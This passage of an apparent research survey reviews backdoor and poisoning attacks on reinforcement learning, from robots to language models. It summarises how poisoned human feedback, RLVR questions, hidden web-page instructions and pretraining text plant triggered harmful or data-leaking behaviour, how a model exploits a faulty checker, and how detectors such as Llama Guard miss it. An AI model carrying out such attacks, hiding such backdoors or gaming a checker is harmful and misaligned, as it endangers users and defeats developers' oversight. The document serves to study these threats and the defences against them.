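Defences that look for a drop in reward would miss Daze. When the agent chooses the target action in response to the trigger, the malicious simulator doesn't carry it out, so the agent's reward hardly changes. A defender might do better by adding test patterns to the observations in separate code. The simulator wouldn't detect that the agent had seen a trigger, so it would carry out the harmful action.

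The more reliable solution is to record clean data somewhere else, such as in a second simulator from an unrelated developer or in the real workplace. How practical this is depends on how much data the defence needs. A robot that acts ten times a second would need about 83 minutes to record the 50,000 steps used in *Recover Triggered States*, but more than four and a half days of continuous operation to record 4 million. Records from the workplace are clean only if the attacker hasn't already placed a trigger there.

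### Limiting what an attacker can gain

Developers can also make backdoors harder to plant or less harmful without detecting the trigger. Keeping training rewards within the task's normal range blocks many attacks that rely on large rewards, as the earlier SleeperNets results in Frogger showed, but it doesn't stop attackers who edit recorded actions or control the dynamics. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that BIRD and SHINE work less well against the reward-limited attack that remains possible, so developers who limit rewards should not rely on those two methods alone.

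Changing the task can limit the damage even if the backdoor works every time. In the earlier delivery example, the robot lost its entire return of 7.29 by taking one wrong step beside an open stairwell. If the owner put up a barrier and the robot only had to spend two steps backing away from it, the loss would be 1.39, the same as in a narrow aisle. The barrier doesn't depend on clean data or on any assumption about the trigger, but the owner has to know which places are dangerous. An attacker could still cause delays by showing the trigger repeatedly.

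## Whether the contrast holds for language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from games and robots, but companies now also train language models partly by reinforcement learning. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents (pretraining), then learns to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning). Both stages resemble classifier training, because the next word in the text serves as the label. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes its own replies and learns from their scores. Here the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next piece of text is the action.

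How much of the contrast with classifiers applies depends on what receives a score and who supplies it:

| | Human preferences | Automatically checked answers | Tool-using agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | One whole reply | One final answer | A task with many actions |
| Source of the score | A network trained on people's choices | A program | Usually a program that checks the result |
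| What people see | The replies they compare | Little beyond average scores | Little beyond average scores |
| Outsiders who could tamper | People who compare replies | Suppliers of questions or checkers | Suppliers of environments, tools or web pages |

### Poisoned human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies, and then train the language model to write replies that score well. This is close to a one-step problem because nothing follows the reply. The attacker therefore has no later loss to outweigh and no environment dynamics to exploit.

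Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who is one of the people comparing replies. The attacker writes harmful requests that contain a trigger word and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. The trained model should then refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and training models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on it.

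A small amount of poisoned data was enough to corrupt the reward model, but changing the trained policy took about ten times as much. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, or 212, the smaller reward model scored the safer reply higher in 42.5% of test pairs with the trigger, compared with 73.3% for one trained on clean data. The poisoned model's accuracy without the trigger did not fall. For both sizes of model, the backdoor appeared in the policy only when 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned.

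The extra stage makes the attack harder because the attacker's choices affect only the reward model. When the policy trains, the attacker controls neither its replies nor their scores. The policy has to write a harmful reply to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reward that reply, just as the warehouse robot had to turn left before an attacker could reward the turn. More poisoned prompts give the policy more chances to write one.

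The reward model also has to strongly prefer the harmful reply when the trigger is present. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, it favoured that reply in only 57.5% of triggered pairs, which gives the policy an inconsistent signal. With 5% poisoned, the share rose to about 72%. The attack also depends on the developer reusing the attacker's prompts when training the policy.

The reward model may not be the whole explanation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model, so it should need much less poison than RLHF if the reward model were the only obstacle. But *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that randomly chosen poison had to make up about 4% to 5% of the data for both DPO and RLHF. Poisoning the most influential pairs instead reduced this to 0.5% for DPO but didn't work for RLHF.

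Learning to prefer a reply also differs from learning to write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs used for DPO. After training, two models preferred the attacker's reply in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote in response to new prompts.

The RLHF backdoor worked even on harmful requests about subjects that the poisoned data did not cover, whereas supervised fine-tuning alone on the same data did not produce such a general backdoor. In this experiment, reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant but potentially more damaging.

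### Answers that a program checks

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right. Training on such checks is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several replies to each prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of a reply with reward r is

A = (r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

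Suppose one reply in a group of eight is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The correct reply has an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. An attacker therefore needs the model to produce the target behaviour occasionally. If it appears in 1% of replies, a group of eight has an 8% chance of containing it.

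*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", because its training uses no human preferences. An attacker can still poison the training questions.

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor without modifying the checker. Each poisoned question combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request, arranged so that a model that refuses the request also fails to earn the reward for the problem. The checker works as intended, but by rewarding right answers it also rewards compliance with the harmful request.

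They added 200 such questions to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 examples and tested five models. With the trigger, the models gave harmful replies between 60.5% and 76.3% of the time, an average increase of about 55 percentage points over the original models. The models performed about as well on the ordinary tasks as they did after clean training.

For one model, they also compared this backdoor with one planted by supervised fine-tuning:

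| Measure | Fine-tuning, 50 poisoned examples | Fine-tuning, 200 | RLVR, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on familiar kinds of request | 67.4% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Attack success on new kinds of request | 27.4% | 38.9% | 81.9% |
| Safety score without the trigger (33.6 before the attack) | 29.3 | 25.5 | 32.1 |
| Attack success after the defence CleanGen | 19.5% | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| Attack success after the defence CROW | 16.0% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

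Planting a backdoor through reinforcement learning took four times as many poisoned examples as fine-tuning to be equally effective on familiar requests. But the resulting backdoor did less damage to the model's ordinary behaviour and was harder to remove with two defences designed for language models. This is some of the most direct evidence that a backdoor can be both harder to plant and harder to remove.

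The main weakness of the attack is its trigger, which is a long set of instructions that a filter could look for. The instructions also raised harmful replies on one test from 2% to 18% in a model without the backdoor. The backdoored model reached 59%, so most of the effect came from the training.

People would probably not notice the poisoned behaviour during training. The mathematics run, with eight replies per question and five passes through the data, produced about 328,000 replies, and the program scored all of them. In RLHF, people read the replies they compare, but nobody has to read those the policy writes later.

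An attacker could also try to tamper with the checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a small GRPO experiment that used a faulty checker, with no attacker involved. During training, the share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The model was already exploiting the fault in more than half of its answers at the start, so training only had to make this behavior more frequent. The fault had no trigger, and there seems to be no published test of a checker that makes mistakes only when a trigger is present.

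Attackers have an easier task when several parties share the training. In decentralised GRPO, different computers generate replies and exchange them, so a malicious participant can supply the target behaviour instead of waiting for the model to try it. GRPO gives every word in a reply the same advantage, so a correct answer can also reinforce unrelated text in the same reply. The attacks in *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) reached success rates of up to 100% within 50 rounds of training on mathematics and coding tasks. Filtering out improbable replies or having another model judge them stopped every attack except one that made correct answers needlessly long.

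### Agents that use tools

A language model that browses websites, runs programs or calls other software is most like the agents in earlier sections. It may take many actions before it receives a reward, and outsiders may supply its environment. Prime Intellect, which runs an open hub for training environments, describes a wave of startups building environments to sell to large AI labs. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* presents a similar hub, where developers can download environments for reinforcement learning.

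*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tests an attacker who controls part of an environment. Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent at work and train a smaller agent to copy it. In the attack, a web page or tool contains hidden instructions that make the teacher send private information to the attacker. The smaller agent then learns to do the same from the recording.

In simulated shop tasks, training on 4,000 recordings, 200 of them poisoned, produced an agent that leaked information every time it saw the instructions, up from 17% of the time before this training. On simulated websites, the rate rose from 41% to 92%. The best of four automatic filters caught 69% of the poisoned website recordings without false alarms, but it missed about 380, and another test had shown that 225 could be enough to start producing a backdoor.

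This attack needs a poisoned environment but not reinforcement learning, because the recorded action serves as the label. Boisvert and colleagues then continued training an agent with a similar backdoor, using GRPO on 200 clean shop tasks. The agent's task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack still succeeded almost 100% of the time. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent had no chance to learn a different response to it. Safety training has also sometimes failed to remove planted behaviour from language models.

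Even with the trigger present, a reward for completed tasks might not have helped, because the agent can leak information and still finish its work. The damage in Atari lowers the agent's return, but stealing a customer's address may not. Defences that search for a drop in reward, such as PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse, could therefore miss such a theft.

Reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach two models to send questions to a server the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. The researchers then ran GRPO with clean questions and correct rewards. Because the server returned correct answers, contacting it earned more reward than working alone, and the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on training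 questions and between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones.

In the games and robot tasks, the target action usually lowered the agent's later reward, so the attacker had to offset that loss. Here the target action raises the reward, so ordinary training reinforces it without any offset. The backdoor still has to appear often enough for GRPO to reinforce it, and a version with less poisoned data did not grow over the same 600 training steps.

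The attack also worked with a trigger. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate of contact on unfamiliar questions rose to about 73% with the trigger and stayed around 7% without it. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was about 30% with the trigger and zero without it.

The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. The server had the answers to every training and test question, and the agents could reach the internet during training. Blocking unknown addresses would have stopped the attack.

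Inspection worked poorly when the inspector was looking for the wrong thing. Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled replies, none of which involved the server. A general-purpose language model, told to look for unauthorised actions, flagged 22 replies, one of them correctly. Lai and colleagues expect that a person looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably notice the contacts with the server. These might be even easier to spot in a log of network addresses.

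The server's answers could also change how the model behaved when it didn't contact the server. The attacker attached insecure code to correct answers, and the model learned to copy both. In Qwen3-8B, the share of insecure code in replies to new programming requests rose from 6% to 72%, while it stayed at 2% in a model without the poisoned fine-tuning data. The insecure code earned no reward itself, but training reinforced it along with the correct answer beside it. A related attempt to make Claude Haiku 4.5 recommend a brand failed because the model refused to copy the advertisement.

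Poison from pretraining can also survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models that later learned to operate a computer by typing commands. They then applied clean fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and counted a prompt as a success if the model issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the success rate for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after GRPO. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rates were 13.1% and 10.5%.

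All three studies plant the backdoor by imitation and then examine how reinforcement learning affects it. None tests whether delayed rewards in a long task make a backdoor harder to plant. Lai and colleagues, for example, allowed only one tool call per question. Rathbun and colleagues showed that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor in a robot through its dynamics alone, but nobody seems to have tested an equivalent attack on a language-model agent.

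### A fixed number of poisoned examples

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that backdooring a language model during pretraining took about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size they tested. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, although 100 were not. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

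The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Souly and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or check whether the pretraining backdoors survived later training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far training has progressed, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

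More complicated behaviour may need more poisoned data. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned data to 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command for only 1.4% of prompts with the rare-string trigger, compared with 20.0% at the full poisoning rate. Their models all trained on the same amount of text, so the results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

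In the nearest result for reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned questions worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes. Their 200 questions are not directly comparable to 200 documents, because the model learned from eight replies to each question in each of five passes, or 8,000 replies in total. Adding clean questions to the dataset would not reduce that number.

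Rando and Tramèr infer the opposite for RLHF, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of triggered prompts the model sees. Two passes of policy training with 3% of the data poisoned produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5% poisoned, even though the model saw more triggered prompts (about 2,550, compared with about 2,100). But the reward model had also been trained on less poisoned data at 3% and was less thoroughly misled, which could explain the difference.

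For agents in games and simulators, nobody appears to have tested the same number of altered steps across different lengths of training. In the inception results, the share of altered steps differed by a factor of 33 between Highway Merge and Frogger, but the number differed only by a factor of three. The number needed may therefore vary less than the share, though the evidence is weak because these are different tasks and neither number is the smallest that would work.
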